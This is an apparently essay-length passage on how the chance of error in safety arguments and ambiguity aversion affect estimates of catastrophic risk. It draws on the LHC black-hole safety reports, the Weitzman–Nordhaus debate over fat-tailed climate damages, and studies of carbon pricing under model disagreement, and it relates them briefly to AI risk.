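A second argument can lower the minimum risk left by possible error in the first. Suppose it too has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, independently of the first, and that the risk if both are flawed is still one in a thousand. Both are flawed only once in a million cases, so the minimum risk drops from one in a million to one in a billion. If the arguments are not independent, and the second is flawed in a tenth of the cases where the first is, the minimum drops only to one in ten million.

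The analysis that CERN relied on in 2008 was built this way. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, argue first that any black hole the LHC could make would decay almost instantly. Their second argument is that a black hole that did not decay would probably have an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have been making charged black holes too, and the Earth and the Sun would have stopped them, with no visible harm so far. A stable black hole could escape this second argument by losing its charge, but that process rests on much the same principles as the decay. The second argument is therefore especially likely to hold if the first fails, so the two together give more assurance than they would if they were independent.

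Their third argument applies even if the black holes are stable and neutral. If extra dimensions change gravity only at distances below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer than the Sun's remaining life to do serious damage. If they change it at distances above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that have in fact survived for a billion years or more. The two ranges overlap, so they cover every case in the model.

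Adding more arguments does not help if they all share a mistaken assumption. Plaga (2008), in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, described a type of black hole that Giddings and Mangano's argument would not rule out, and attributed the disagreement to their starting assumptions, not to a technical mistake. It therefore helps to have different people build the arguments. Ord and colleagues recommend independent replication and a "red team" that tries to show that the danger is real.

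### Error can also lower an estimate

It is tempting to conclude that doubt about an argument always makes a catastrophe more likely. Rearranging the formula shows otherwise:

P(X) − P(X given A) = P(not A) · [P(X given not A) − P(X given A)].

Allowing for error in an argument raises the estimated probability of a catastrophe if the catastrophe is more likely when the argument fails than when it holds, and lowers it if the catastrophe is less likely. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes this as moving back towards the prior, the probability one would have assigned without the argument. If an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, the possibility of a bug should bring that down towards 50%. A one in a billion chance of winning a lottery with a billion players needs no such correction, because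 it already matches the prior. The essay adds that an argument one trusts at 99% can reduce a probability by at most a factor of a hundred.

Ord and colleagues accept that allowing for error lowers very high estimates. They consider the effect on moderately high ones trivial, perhaps the difference between 10% and 10.001%. This calculation adds the second term of the formula but leaves out the fall in the first. With the figures from the worked example, 10% would become 9.99%. The change is small only because the argument in that example is 99.9% likely to be sound. It is hard to see how any current argument about the probability of an AI catastrophe could deserve that much trust, especially one that multiplies several uncertain steps.

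Suppose instead that an argument about AI has an even chance of being sound:

| Belief without the argument | Argument gives 0.01% | Argument gives 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.0055% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 10% | 15% |

The possibility that an argument is wrong should move its estimate towards what one would have believed without the argument, which is a simple kind of shrinkage. As with the collider reports, this raises a 0.01% estimate of AI risk, often by a large factor, unless one would otherwise have believed something even lower. A 10% estimate can move in either direction, depending on whether one would otherwise have believed a lower or higher figure.

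Allowing for error in an argument can raise a tiny estimate a thousandfold, but it cannot reduce a 10% estimate below 5% unless the argument is more likely than not to be flawed. Someone who would otherwise put the risk at 0.1%, but has an argument for 10%, can justify refusing the safeguard only if they trust that argument less than 19%. This is the same threshold as in the safeguard example, with trust in the argument replacing credence in the high figure. Someone who would otherwise put the risk at 10%, but has an argument for 0.01%, must trust that argument at about 80% or more to justify refusing.

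The correction applies only to estimates that assume the argument behind them is sound. Some people who give a 10% probability of AI catastrophe have already allowed for the chance that their reasoning is wrong. Adjusting their figure again would count the same doubt twice.

### Is the risk under a flawed argument invented?

The weakest part of the method is P(X given not A). Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value it should take for the LHC, and the result depends on it heavily. The table keeps the calculated risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand, with a population of 6.5 billion:

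| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 6,500 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 in 1 billion | 13 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 6.5 |

Most of the dramatic increase disappears in the second row. Ord and colleagues' discussion of the LHC shows how little basis there is for estimating the risk given a flaw. They calculate that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, that risk would have to be below 0.15%. They say it would be too bold to assume this without further argument, but their worked example assumed 0.1%.

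Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects to a similar move in arguments about the long-term future, where writers assign a claim a 1% chance without new evidence and then rely on the enormous stakes to complete the argument. He calls these figures "manufactured probabilities". Anyone can invent a disaster, such as a future in which everyone must listen to Christmas carols for ever, and he would give that example a probability below 10^-100. He argues that most detailed claims about the distant future must have tiny probabilities because so many are mutually exclusive.

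The philosopher Richard Chappell replies in a comment on the post that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, so neither side can treat its own starting point as the default. This seems right, but it doesn't show that any particular figure is reasonable. For colliders, there was at least a physical mechanism that specialists took seriously enough to study. Ord and colleagues also distinguish risks that have a plausible mechanism from those that don't when they consider whether their method would forbid dropping a pencil. Nothing plausibly connects the pencil to the end of the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause the disaster as dropping it, and the two risks cancel.

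They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that reports should be taken at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk would still rise to about one in ten million. But this calculation assumes that if their method is right, their one-in-a-million figure is right too. It therefore does not answer the complaint that one of the inputs is invented.

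However, the complaint does not support using the reported figure unchanged, because that also requires a value for P(X given not A), unless the argument is certainly sound. In the example, the total stays at one in a billion only if the catastrophe is no more likely when the safety argument fails than when it holds. A safety report that assumes its own physics is correct contains no evidence for this.

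## Climate catastrophe: when expected losses have no limit

A collider that destroyed the Earth would do a known amount of damage, so the dispute over colliders was about probability alone. Climate change adds uncertainty about how bad the worst outcome would be. The economist Martin Weitzman proved in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that, under certain assumptions, this uncertainty makes the expected benefit of a little more future consumption infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

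The theorem depends on fat tails. Under a normal distribution, an outcome more than three standard deviations above the mean has a probability of 0.13%. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021) compares this with a power-law distribution with an exponent of three, where the probability is 1.5%. A new record for the 100-metre dash is usually close to the old one, but when a distribution has a fat tail, the next record may be far beyond the last, so past extremes are a poor guide to future ones.

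Weitzman's main example was climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Averaging 22 published studies, he estimated about a 5% chance that it exceeds 7°C and about a 1% chance that it exceeds 10°C. After allowing for gases that warming might release from permafrost and the seabed, he assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He admitted that these were "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", but argued that their crudeness made them harder to ignore. In *Some Basic Economics of Extreme Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman adds that carbon dioxide stayed between 180 and 300 parts per million for 800,000 years and had since reached 385, so the ice-core record contains no similar episode.

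### How an unknown spread leads to infinity

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Present consumption is 1, and future consumption, after climate damage, is C. Utility has constant relative risk aversion:

U(C) = C^(1 − η) / (1 − η),

where η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The value of one more small unit, called marginal utility, is C^(−η). If η is 2, that unit is worth 100 times as much to people who have a tenth of today's consumption. The amount of present consumption worth giving up for one more certain unit in the future is

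M = β · E[C^(−η)],

where β is the discount applied to future utility.

Suppose that growth, the logarithm of C, has a normal distribution with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s. Then

M = β · exp(−ημ + η²s²/2),

which is finite. But nobody knows s. Weitzman's decision-maker starts with a prior proportional to s^(−k) and updates it on n observations, which loosely represent the findings of n studies. After updating, the probability density of large values of s falls roughly as s^−(n + k). To find M, the decision-maker has to average the formula over all these values. The term exp(η²s²/2) grows faster than any power of s can shrink, so the average is infinite however large n is.

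The same averaging turns the normal distribution of growth into a Student-t distribution, which looks almost normal in the middle but has fat tails. With ten degrees of freedom, growth that falls below the mean by at least five times the estimated spread is about 900 times as likely as under the normal curve. More data bring the two curves closer together, but the tail stays fat with any finite amount of data, because a finite record contains few or no extreme events.

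This still follows the expected-utility rule of using mean probabilities, but uncertainty about the spread affects the decision here because it raises the mean probability of extreme losses. He suggests that economists may therefore not need ambiguity aversion to explain why people fear unknown risks more than known ones.

### Does damage grow faster than probability falls?

William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, a draft by the economist who built the best-known climate-economy model, simplified the theorem by using a power law for consumption itself. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction x of today's level is proportional to x^κ, and that there is a 1% chance of losing at least 90%. With η equal to 2, the calculation for two values of κ looks like this:

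| Consumption left | Marginal utility | Probability if κ = 3 | Product | Probability if κ = 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

If κ is 3, each further step into the tail adds about a tenth as much as the one before, and the total is finite. If κ is 1, each step adds ten times as much, and the total has no limit. In general, the total is finite only when κ is greater than η. A fat tail therefore doesn't produce the theorem's result unless the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk.

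Weitzman's own assumptions are more extreme, because he gives the logarithm of consumption a fat tail. Going from a thousandth of today's consumption to a millionth only doubles the size of the logarithm. If the density falls with an exponent of ten, the lower outcome is about a thousand times less likely, while marginal utility is a million times higher. With such a tail, expected marginal utility is infinite for any positive η.

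### What survival is worth

People would die long before their consumption fell to a millionth of today's level. Weitzman therefore set a floor under consumption, which he derived from λ, a parameter for how much people will pay to reduce their risk of death. For an individual, λ is the value of a statistical life, about 100 times yearly consumption. For civilisation it is presumably much larger, but nobody knows how much. If η is 2, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption when λ is 100, and about 0.1% when λ is 1,000. The floor makes M finite, but M grows without limit as λ increases, which is the formal statement of Weitzman's theorem.

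He gives an example with a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If λ is 1,000, it would be worth giving up 83% of consumption to avoid it. The figure is 33% if λ is 100 and 98% if λ is 10,000. We can't use climate science to choose among these answers.

Weitzman advised economists to stop presenting cost-benefit estimates of climate policy as accurate and objective, and to say how far the results depend on the damage assumed at high temperatures and on where the modeller cut off the tail. He thought that anyone who leaves the tail out should have to show why it doesn't matter. He did not conclude that society should spend nearly everything on preventing climate change.

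Estimates of the damage from extreme warming can depend heavily on the choice of damage formula. Most models multiply consumption by 1/(1 + aT²), where T is the warming. Weitzman preferred exp(−aT²). If both formulas are set to give a 2% loss at 2.5°C, they give similar losses at 5°C, 7.5% and 7.8%. At 20°C the losses are 57% and 73%, and no observations exist to decide between them.

He also wanted research to concentrate on the tail, including ways to prevent the most extreme outcomes. One was geoengineering, such as putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that cutting emissions after a catastrophe became visible might be too late, so he favoured studying a fast emergency method in advance. This advice is sensible if much of the expected loss is in the tail, even if the expected loss is finite.

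### Can evidence rule out the tail?

Nordhaus argued that Weitzman had exaggerated the chance of extreme warming. Weitzman averaged the upper limits of the 22 studies, but studies that use different data should together give a narrower range than a typical study does alone. Nordhaus also used 400,000 years of ice-core data to bound climate sensitivity. Carbon dioxide causes warming, but warming also releases carbon dioxide, so the historical correlation overstates the effect of carbon dioxide on temperature. He therefore treated the estimate from this correlation as an upper limit and proposed cutting off the distribution at about 12°C.

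Physics may also set a limit. Antony Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, describes a simple climate model in which the planet takes longer to reach its final temperature when climate sensitivity is higher. Warming at any given date therefore has a maximum, even if sensitivity has no upper limit.

But a limit on temperature doesn't limit the damage. Conte and Kelly describe a calculation by Christopher Costello and colleagues in which people would pay 3 to 5% of consumption to avoid all climate damage, wherever the temperature limit lies between 20°C and 50°C. That calculation assumes that 11°C of warming would cost only 20% of output. Millner objects that under the usual damage formulas, people still have something to consume even at temperatures that would boil their blood. If consumption can reach zero at a temperature below the limit, any positive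 probability of reaching that temperature makes the expected loss infinite when η is 1 or more. So the criticism that temperature has a limit defeats Weitzman's model, but the theorem can be rebuilt without a fat tail in temperature.

Nordhaus then looked at past economic collapses. In 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, output per person fell by at least 15% in 11% of ten-year periods and by more than half in 1.1%. The estimated exponent was 4.2 for all these disasters and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%, though the second figure is very uncertain and relies heavily on data from Liberia. He concluded that the tail was not fat enough to make expected losses unlimited, because with an exponent of 3 that would require an η of at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

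This seems too reassuring. Nordhaus's exponents, like κ in the table, describe the chance of a fall of at least a given size, so with an exponent of 3, expected marginal utility becomes infinite once η reaches 3. The threshold of 4 applies to expected utility itself. For the largest collapses, an η of about 2.4 would be enough to make expected marginal utility infinite, not far above the value of 2 that Weitzman used. Countries in ruins could also trade with the rest of the world and receive aid, which would not be possible in a global collapse.

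### Does an infinite value settle any policy?

John Horowitz, Andreas Lange and Larry Karp made a different criticism, which Millner discusses. An infinite M means only that the first unit of protection has infinite value. Once society has set aside some consumption that is certain to reach the future, future consumption can't fall to zero, and the value of further units becomes finite. Karp showed that society would never transfer more than half its consumption in this way.

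Millner replies that no climate policy delivers a guaranteed amount of consumption. Cutting emissions only changes the odds. Suppose that at high temperatures consumption falls as T^(−γ) and the probability density of warming falls as T^(−g). The expected loss is then finite only if

g > 1 + γ(η − 1).

A common estimate has g equal to 2 if carbon dioxide doubles. To satisfy the condition, η must then be below 1.5 if γ is 2, as in Nordhaus's model, or below 1.15 if γ is 6.7, as Weitzman estimates. If η is higher, a policy has to thin the tail enough to satisfy the condition. If no policy can do this, the expected loss is infinite whatever society does. Millner's reply therefore answers the criticism of the theorem, but in that last case expected utility cannot rank the policies in the ordinary way.

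Being able to change policy later makes the problem less severe. Conte and Kelly report simulations in which temperature observations narrow the tail considerably within a few decades, early enough to adjust policy. Learning takes longer when the dangerous feedbacks are slow, but there is also more time to respond.

### Is any outcome infinitely bad?

In Nordhaus's most damaging example, society could deflect an asteroid for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay even when the probability of a collision is 10^−1,000,000. Nobody would accept this, and Millner agrees that the utility function is at fault. Economists use this function, constant relative risk aversion, largely because it is convenient, and expected utility theory does not require it.

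He suggests a function that behaves similarly at ordinary levels of consumption but has a finite value and a finite slope at zero. An extra parameter, ν, controls how the function behaves near zero. In his example with a very fat tail, M is always finite, but it changes by a factor of about 100 million as ν goes from 0.001 to 1, and relatively little when ν is above 1. He also cites a theorem by Graciela Chichilnisky, which implies that with bounded utility, a preference between two policies doesn't depend on events of sufficiently small probability.

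Bounding utility removes the duty to pay for protection against absurdly improbable events, but the size of the bound determines how improbable an event must be before it can be ignored. The safeguard's break-even probability of 2% would fall to 0.002% if the catastrophe cost a million units instead of 1,000. According to Conte and Kelly, Stephen Newbold and Adam Daigneault found the same sensitivity in climate policy. Avoiding all warming was worth 10% of consumption a year if consumption could not fall below 0.5% of its current level, and 99% if the floor was one ten-millionth. In Nordhaus's model, eliminating emissions would cost about 7.4% of world output, so even the 10% figure could justify eliminating them, as an infinite loss would seem to demand.

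Governments spend little on asteroid defence, and Nordhaus infers from this that people do not regard catastrophe as infinitely bad. Millner warns that this conclusion may not hold for society as a whole. He constructs a population in which every person's utility has a lower bound but the total across people does not, because a tiny minority is extraordinarily averse to risk. The example relies on an extreme spread of attitudes to risk, so it is better evidence of a gap in Nordhaus's inference than of infinite losses.

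### Testing models for a fat tail

Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, looked for fat tails in the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They ran three climate-economy models, DICE, PAGE and FUND, 100,000 times each with different values for the uncertain inputs. They then estimated a tail index, which measures how quickly very high costs become rarer as their size increases. An index below 1 means the average cost is infinite, which they treat as the dismal theorem. An index between 1 and 2 means the average is finite but the variance is infinite.

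The estimates below use an η of 1 and one of several estimation methods. The PAGE and FUND estimates give more weight to losses in poor countries. The columns show the annual discount rate on future welfare.

| Model | 0.1% a year | 1% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 6.6 | 9.0 | 17.1 |
| PAGE | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| FUND | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.5 |

Only FUND had a tail fat enough for the theorem, and only at low discount rates. This is partly due to how the models were built. In DICE, damage removes a share of consumption, so it can never remove all of it. FUND subtracts damage from consumption, which makes a complete loss possible. PAGE also subtracts damage, but it restricts its uncertain inputs to fixed ranges, so its thin tail is weak evidence that the real risk has one.

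Anthoff and Tol also analysed 2,786 published estimates from 148 papers. The index was about 1.2, with a standard error of 0.3, so they could neither reject nor establish the hypothesis that the average is infinite. Many of the estimates come from the same few models, so they are not independent observations of the climate. The test is most useful as a warning that a model's users should not base a carbon price on its average if that average keeps rising as they add more runs.

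### Which possibilities belong in the model?

The philosopher Corey Dethier argues in *Methodologies of Uncertainty* that better data and mathematics won't settle the dispute between Weitzman and Nordhaus. Both think the collapse of civilisation is unlikely, but neither claims to know how unlikely. Weitzman would include it in the calculation because nobody can rule it out, while Nordhaus would leave it out until someone can estimate its probability. Nordhaus's reasons are practical: a single modeller can't foresee every danger, expert panels are better placed to judge the rest, and governments can revise their policies when surprises occur.

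Dethier compares this to a problem about belief. Suppose you work out a sum and then learn that you may have taken a drug that impairs arithmetic. Some philosophers think you should keep believing your answer if the original evidence supports it, even while you doubt that you should. Others think the doubt should make you less confident in the answer. Weitzman's position resembles the second view, as does the method Ord and colleagues applied to collider safety.

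Leaving out an outcome amounts to giving it a probability of zero, which ignorance doesn't justify. But including every outcome that nobody can rule out would mean including alien invasions. Weitzman dealt with this by comparing how much people know about each danger. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids strike, and natural selection has already tested countless genetic changes, which gives some reassurance about modified crops. There is no comparable evidence to limit estimates of how much harm the current rapid release of greenhouse gases could do. This seems a reasonable way to choose which outcomes to include, though it relies heavily on judgement.

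Including more catastrophes can also weaken the case for preventing any one of them, for the reason Thorstad gave about dangerous worlds. Dethier recommends that economists work out where the two approaches would lead to different policies, since they may differ less in practice than in theory.

### What carries over to AI

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among the few dangers that might be as bad as climate change, and Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement" as a possible tail event. In 2009, Weitzman thought climate change was the more serious threat, but said this judgment might be little more than intuition.

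His infinite expected loss does not apply to human extinction if only people now alive count. Even if extinction were certain, the expected loss couldn't exceed about eight billion lives, or $80 quadrillion at the $10 million per life that Jones uses. Extinction also may not be a tail event, if its probability is anywhere near 10%.

The answer still depends heavily on the limit set on losses. If the 1,000 units in the safeguard example stand for the deaths of everyone alive, counting Bostrom's 10^16 future people instead would multiply the loss by more than a million and lower the probability needed to justify the safeguard from 2% to less than two in 100 million. Both limits are finite, and we cannot use evidence about AI to choose between them. A limit based on extinction also assumes that nothing worse could happen, which someone worried about permanent enslavement might deny.

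Millner adds that Weitzman's model ignores the fall in population that a catastrophe would cause. He prefers to calculate total welfare by multiplying the number of people alive by their average welfare above a chosen minimum. Very few people would be alive when consumption was close to zero, so their extreme poverty would affect the total less. Extinction counts as zero, and the loss is the welfare people would otherwise have had. That loss is finite if population and welfare are finite, but its size depends on how many future people are included.

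AI's benefits may also have a long tail, for example if it greatly speeds up economic growth or medical research. Under Weitzman's utility function with η equal to 2, even unlimited consumption would justify accepting an extinction risk of only about 1% if λ is 100, or 0.1% if λ is 1,000. This limit disappears if η is 1 or less, and it does not apply to benefits from longer lives or more people. If the expected benefit and the expected loss are both infinite, we cannot use expected utility to compare them, and cutting off only one of the tails would determine the answer.

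## Pricing carbon when climate models disagree

Most climate-policy models produce finite results, so economists can use them to measure how much a dislike of ambiguity changes a carbon price or an emissions target. The effects they have found range from almost no change to more than a doubling of a policy's value.

In these calculations, economists take several estimates of an uncertain quantity, such as climate sensitivity, the damage from warming, or the temperature at which an ocean current collapses. They give each estimate a weight and work out the expected welfare under each one. They then combine the results using a rule, usually the smooth ambiguity model, that penalises the spread between them. Expected utility ignores this spread.

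The smooth rule in effect gives more weight to the worst models. In the safeguard example, with the same parameter of 0.02, someone without the safeguard values a small reduction in risk as if their credence in the 10% figure were 88% instead of 50%. With the safeguard, the two expected losses are closer together, so this effective credence is 73%. The extra weight on the pessimistic model therefore depends on the policy as well as on the planner's attitude.

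### Disagreement about climate sensitivity

Millner, Dietz and Heal (2013), in *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, used 20 published probability distributions for climate sensitivity. The distributions came from studies that used different models, data and statistical methods, and climate scientists had no objective way to rank them, so the three economists gave them equal weight. They used DICE, Nordhaus's climate-economy model, to compare business as usual with a policy meant to hold carbon dioxide at 560 parts per million, twice the pre-industrial level. They expressed the policy's benefit as a percentage increase in consumption and set the coefficient of ambiguity aversion at 10, the top of the range that other economists had inferred from experiments.

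The effect of ambiguity aversion depended on the damage formula. DICE's standard formula gives a loss of 1.7% of output at 2.5°C of warming and 6.5% at 5°C. Weitzman's steeper 2012 formula gives the same loss at 2.5°C but 25% at 5°C. Ambiguity aversion made very little difference with the standard formula, but with the steeper one and a discount rate of 0.1% a year on future welfare, it raised the benefit of the policy from 20% to about 45%.

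This is because the important disagreements between the 20 distributions are about very high sensitivities. If a very hot world is only slightly poorer than a mild one, it hardly matters which distribution is right. Under the steep formula, ambiguity aversion affected the result about as much as η, the parameter for how quickly extra consumption loses value. Millner and colleagues point out that economists usually estimate the loss from around 2.5°C of warming, then extend the curve to higher temperatures without data.

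Their 45% is also the value of a whole policy, so we can't convert it directly into a carbon price. The model fixes both emissions plans in advance, so people would stick to business as usual even after learning that climate sensitivity was disastrously high. This makes the worst cases worse than they would be if governments responded.

### Letting the planner respond

*Pricing an Unknown Climate* (Jensen and Traeger, 2022) uses a version of DICE in which the planner learns. Each year the planner observes the temperature, updates a distribution for climate sensitivity by Bayes' rule, and chooses the best policy given its current beliefs and the learning still to come. Raising the coefficient of ambiguity aversion from 0 to 80 increased the 2015 carbon price by less than $4.

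Ambiguity aversion had a much larger effect away from the best policy, raising the social cost of carbon by up to about 150% when there was far more carbon in the air and much more uncertainty than a good policy would allow. Jensen and Traeger think this explains why studies of fixed policies find large effects. If future governments won't react to bad news, present governments should charge more for carbon. But Jensen and Traeger question whether it makes sense to set today's tax on the assumption that better-informed future governments will ignore what they know.

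Jensen and Traeger's small figure also depends on an assumption that makes extreme outcomes very unlikely. To keep the learning simple, they gave climate sensitivity a normal distribution with a mean of 3°C and a variance of 3. This puts the chance of a sensitivity above 10°C at about 1 in 40,000, compared with Weitzman's estimate of 1 in 100. It also implies a 4% chance that carbon dioxide cools the planet. They acknowledge that a fat tail might increase the effect. Their result is good evidence that learning and adjustment make ambiguity aversion matter less when the tail is thin, but it doesn't show whether this holds for a fat tail.

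Abrupt changes seem a harder test, because a planner might learn about a threshold only by crossing it. In *Ambiguous tipping points* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016), the planner does not know the probability of triggering a lasting change in the climate. Ambiguity aversion can affect the carbon tax in two ways, because the tax changes the chance of tipping and because its value differs before and after tipping. Lemoine and Traeger found that ambiguity aversion increased the best tax "only by a small amount".

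The decision rule matters too. Several studies that found large effects used maxmin expected utility or a similar rule called robust control, which Jensen and Traeger treat as infinite ambiguity aversion. Jensen and Traeger could not usefully apply these worst-case rules because their distribution includes worlds that are far too bad. In 2020, Loïc Berger and Massimo Marinacci reviewed the rules used in climate economics and compared how they affect emissions cuts in one simple model, so that differences in the results come from the rules and not from different climate models.

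### Disagreement about a catastrophe

*Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion* (Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni, 2017) starts from an earlier study of expert opinion. Zickfeld and colleagues had asked 12 climate scientists how likely the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries heat northwards from the tropics, was to collapse at different levels of warming. Of the 11 who answered, two put the probability at 90% for 6°C of warming by 2100, while three put it at zero for every temperature.

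Berger and colleagues added this possible collapse to DICE as a permanent 20% loss of output that either begins in 2100 or never happens. Their planner has separate coefficients for aversion to risk and to disagreement between the experts. When the two coefficients are equal, the planner is neutral towards ambiguity and averages the experts' probabilities.

| Catastrophe possible? | Risk aversion | Aversion to disagreement | Carbon price in 2015, per tonne | Cut in emissions, 2010–2100 |
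|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | $17.70 | – |
| Yes | 0 | 0 | $20.40 | 13% |
| Yes | 1 | 1 | $20.80 | 15% |
| Yes | 1 | 10 | $21.50 | 19% |
| Yes | 10 | 10 | $27.00 | 42% |

The highest price in the table, $27, therefore involves no ambiguity aversion. Including the catastrophe adds about $3 to the price, and raising both coefficients from 1 to 10 adds another $6. Raising only the aversion to disagreement adds 70 cents. Berger and colleagues conclude that a robust policy requires significantly larger emissions cuts. Their results as a whole support this, but most of the increase in the price comes from including the catastrophe and from ordinary risk aversion.

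Ambiguity aversion would matter more if the collapse were more expensive. With risk aversion at 4, raising the aversion to disagreement from 0 to 10 reduces emissions by about 1% if the collapse costs 10% of output, 8% if it costs 20%, and 20% if it costs 30%. These figures overstate the effect of ambiguity aversion, because a planner with risk aversion of 4 and aversion to disagreement of 0 likes ambiguity. Berger and colleagues based the 20% cost on the average size of past economic disasters, none of which involved the loss of an ocean current, and they describe it as speculative.

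### When every model may be wrong

In *Pricing Uncertainty Induced by Climate Change* (2020), Barnett, Brock and Hansen divide uncertainty into three layers. Risk is uncertainty within a model that gives known probabilities. Ambiguity is uncertainty about how much weight each model deserves. Misspecification is the possibility that all the models have unknown flaws, the problem Ord and colleagues raised about collider safety reports. A planner who averages over every available model has dealt with the first two layers but not the third.

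In their very simple climate model, warming is proportional to total carbon emissions. Climate models disagree about how much warming each trillion tonnes of carbon causes. The average across a group of them is 1.7°C, with 5% of the distribution below 0.9°C and 5% above 2.5°C. They use two damage curves, one close to Nordhaus's estimates and another that becomes much steeper at higher temperatures.

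These two uncertainties multiply. If damage grows with the square of warming, the range from 0.9°C to 2.5°C makes the damage from a trillion tonnes uncertain by a factor of about eight. If the damage curve is also uncertain by a factor of three, the total uncertainty is a factor of about 24. Barnett and his colleagues therefore warn against estimating the effects of the two uncertainties separately and adding them.

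Jensen and Traeger describe the resulting increase in the carbon price as economically significant. They note that Barnett and colleagues' planner doesn't learn over time, whereas theirs does. The studies also differ in their damage curves, how they model preferences, and whether they allow for misspecification. The gap between their results is therefore weak evidence about how much any one of these features matters.

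### When ambiguity aversion favours doing less

Ambiguity aversion raised the value of cutting emissions in all these studies, but it doesn't always do so. Millner and colleagues show that it raises the value of policies that bring the models' expected outcomes closer together. An ambiguity-averse planner therefore does more of a policy that helps most in the models with the worst prospects, and less of one that helps most in the models where outcomes were already good.

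A policy whose effectiveness is unknown can increase the spread of expected losses. Suppose the probability of catastrophe in the safeguard example is known to be 5.05%, but the safeguard is equally likely to remove all of the risk or none of it. It still halves the risk on average, so it is worth 25.25 units under expected utility, as before. But it replaces a known expected loss of 50.5 units with one of either 0 or 50.5 units, plus the price. Under the smooth rule, the highest acceptable price falls to about 19 units. A maxmin decision-maker would pay nothing, because in the worst case the safeguard is useless.

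| What is unknown | Highest price, expected utility | Highest price, smooth rule |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of catastrophe | 25.25 | About 41 |
| Whether the safeguard works | 25.25 | About 19 |
| Both, independently | 25.25 | About 24 |

In the last row the two effects nearly cancel, and ambiguity aversion slightly lowers the price. Someone who argues that ambiguity strengthens the case for a precaution therefore has to show that the danger is more ambiguous than the remedy.

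Berger and colleagues find a similar condition for catastrophes. Ambiguity aversion tends to favour larger emissions cuts if experts disagree less about the probability of catastrophe under larger cuts, and smaller cuts if they disagree more. The scientists in their data disagreed less at lower temperatures, so ambiguity aversion favoured larger cuts. But suppose some scientists thought the collapse was already unavoidable and others thought deep cuts would prevent it. They might agree that the collapse was very likely if emissions continued, but disagree completely about what would happen after deep cuts. An ambiguity-averse planner would then have a reason to cut less.

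Another effect depends on whether the planner's ambiguity aversion weakens as expected welfare rises. If it does, the planner has an extra reason to invest in a better future, because higher welfare would make the remaining ambiguity easier to bear. If ambiguity aversion grows with welfare, the effect gives the planner a reason to cut emissions less. Berger and colleagues tested the effect using hypothetical experts whose disagreement was the same at every temperature, and found it barely visible except at very high levels of ambiguity aversion.

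Peixin Liu and co-authors modelled ambiguity about both the danger and the remedy in *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (KeAi, 2025). Aversion to ambiguity about climate sensitivity or economic damage increased emissions cuts, while aversion to ambiguity about the cost-effectiveness of the cuts reduced them. Millner and colleagues had argued that the first effect should usually outweigh the second, because even a pessimistic estimate of the cost of holding carbon dioxide at 450 parts per million, about 10% of world output, is small compared with a lasting global catastrophe. Their argument is plausible, but it is a judgement, not a result of their model, which had no ambiguity about costs.

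Uncertainty about a remedy can also be a reason to work on it. *How Should Climate Change Uncertainty Impact Social Valuation and Policy?* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2024) found that uncertainty about technological innovation mattered more than any other kind. A prudent planner's best policy still included immediate emissions cuts and substantial spending on research.

### What the climate models could draw on

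Climate economists began with a physical theory. Millner and colleagues consider its basic principles, such as the fact that carbon dioxide traps heat, beyond dispute, and think only the detailed predictions are ambiguous. Scientists had turned those principles into competing models whose numerical results could be compared with temperature records. Economists also had a damage function, although the most important part of it was largely guesswork.

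AI has no comparable theory that predicts how likely a catastrophe is under different policies. Berger and colleagues' study is the nearest parallel among the climate studies because it used experts' opinions about an event nobody had observed. But each scientist estimated the event's probability at several levels of warming, so the planner could calculate how much a given emissions cut would change that probability according to each of them. A planner can't do this with a single figure, such as Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for AI, because it doesn't show how much a precaution would change the probability. AI experts could give conditional estimates too, but they would first have to agree on a quantity that policy can change and that the danger depends on, as the ocean current depends on temperature.

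The small effects of ambiguity aversion in some climate studies may not carry over to AI either. The planner in Jensen and Traeger's model can observe temperatures for decades and correct the policy as evidence arrives. If the first clear evidence about AI risk were the catastrophe itself, ambiguity aversion could have a much larger effect on what to do beforehand. Whether it favored more or less precaution would depend on whether people were more unsure about the danger or about the precaution.

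## Planning water supplies without agreed probabilities: robust decision making

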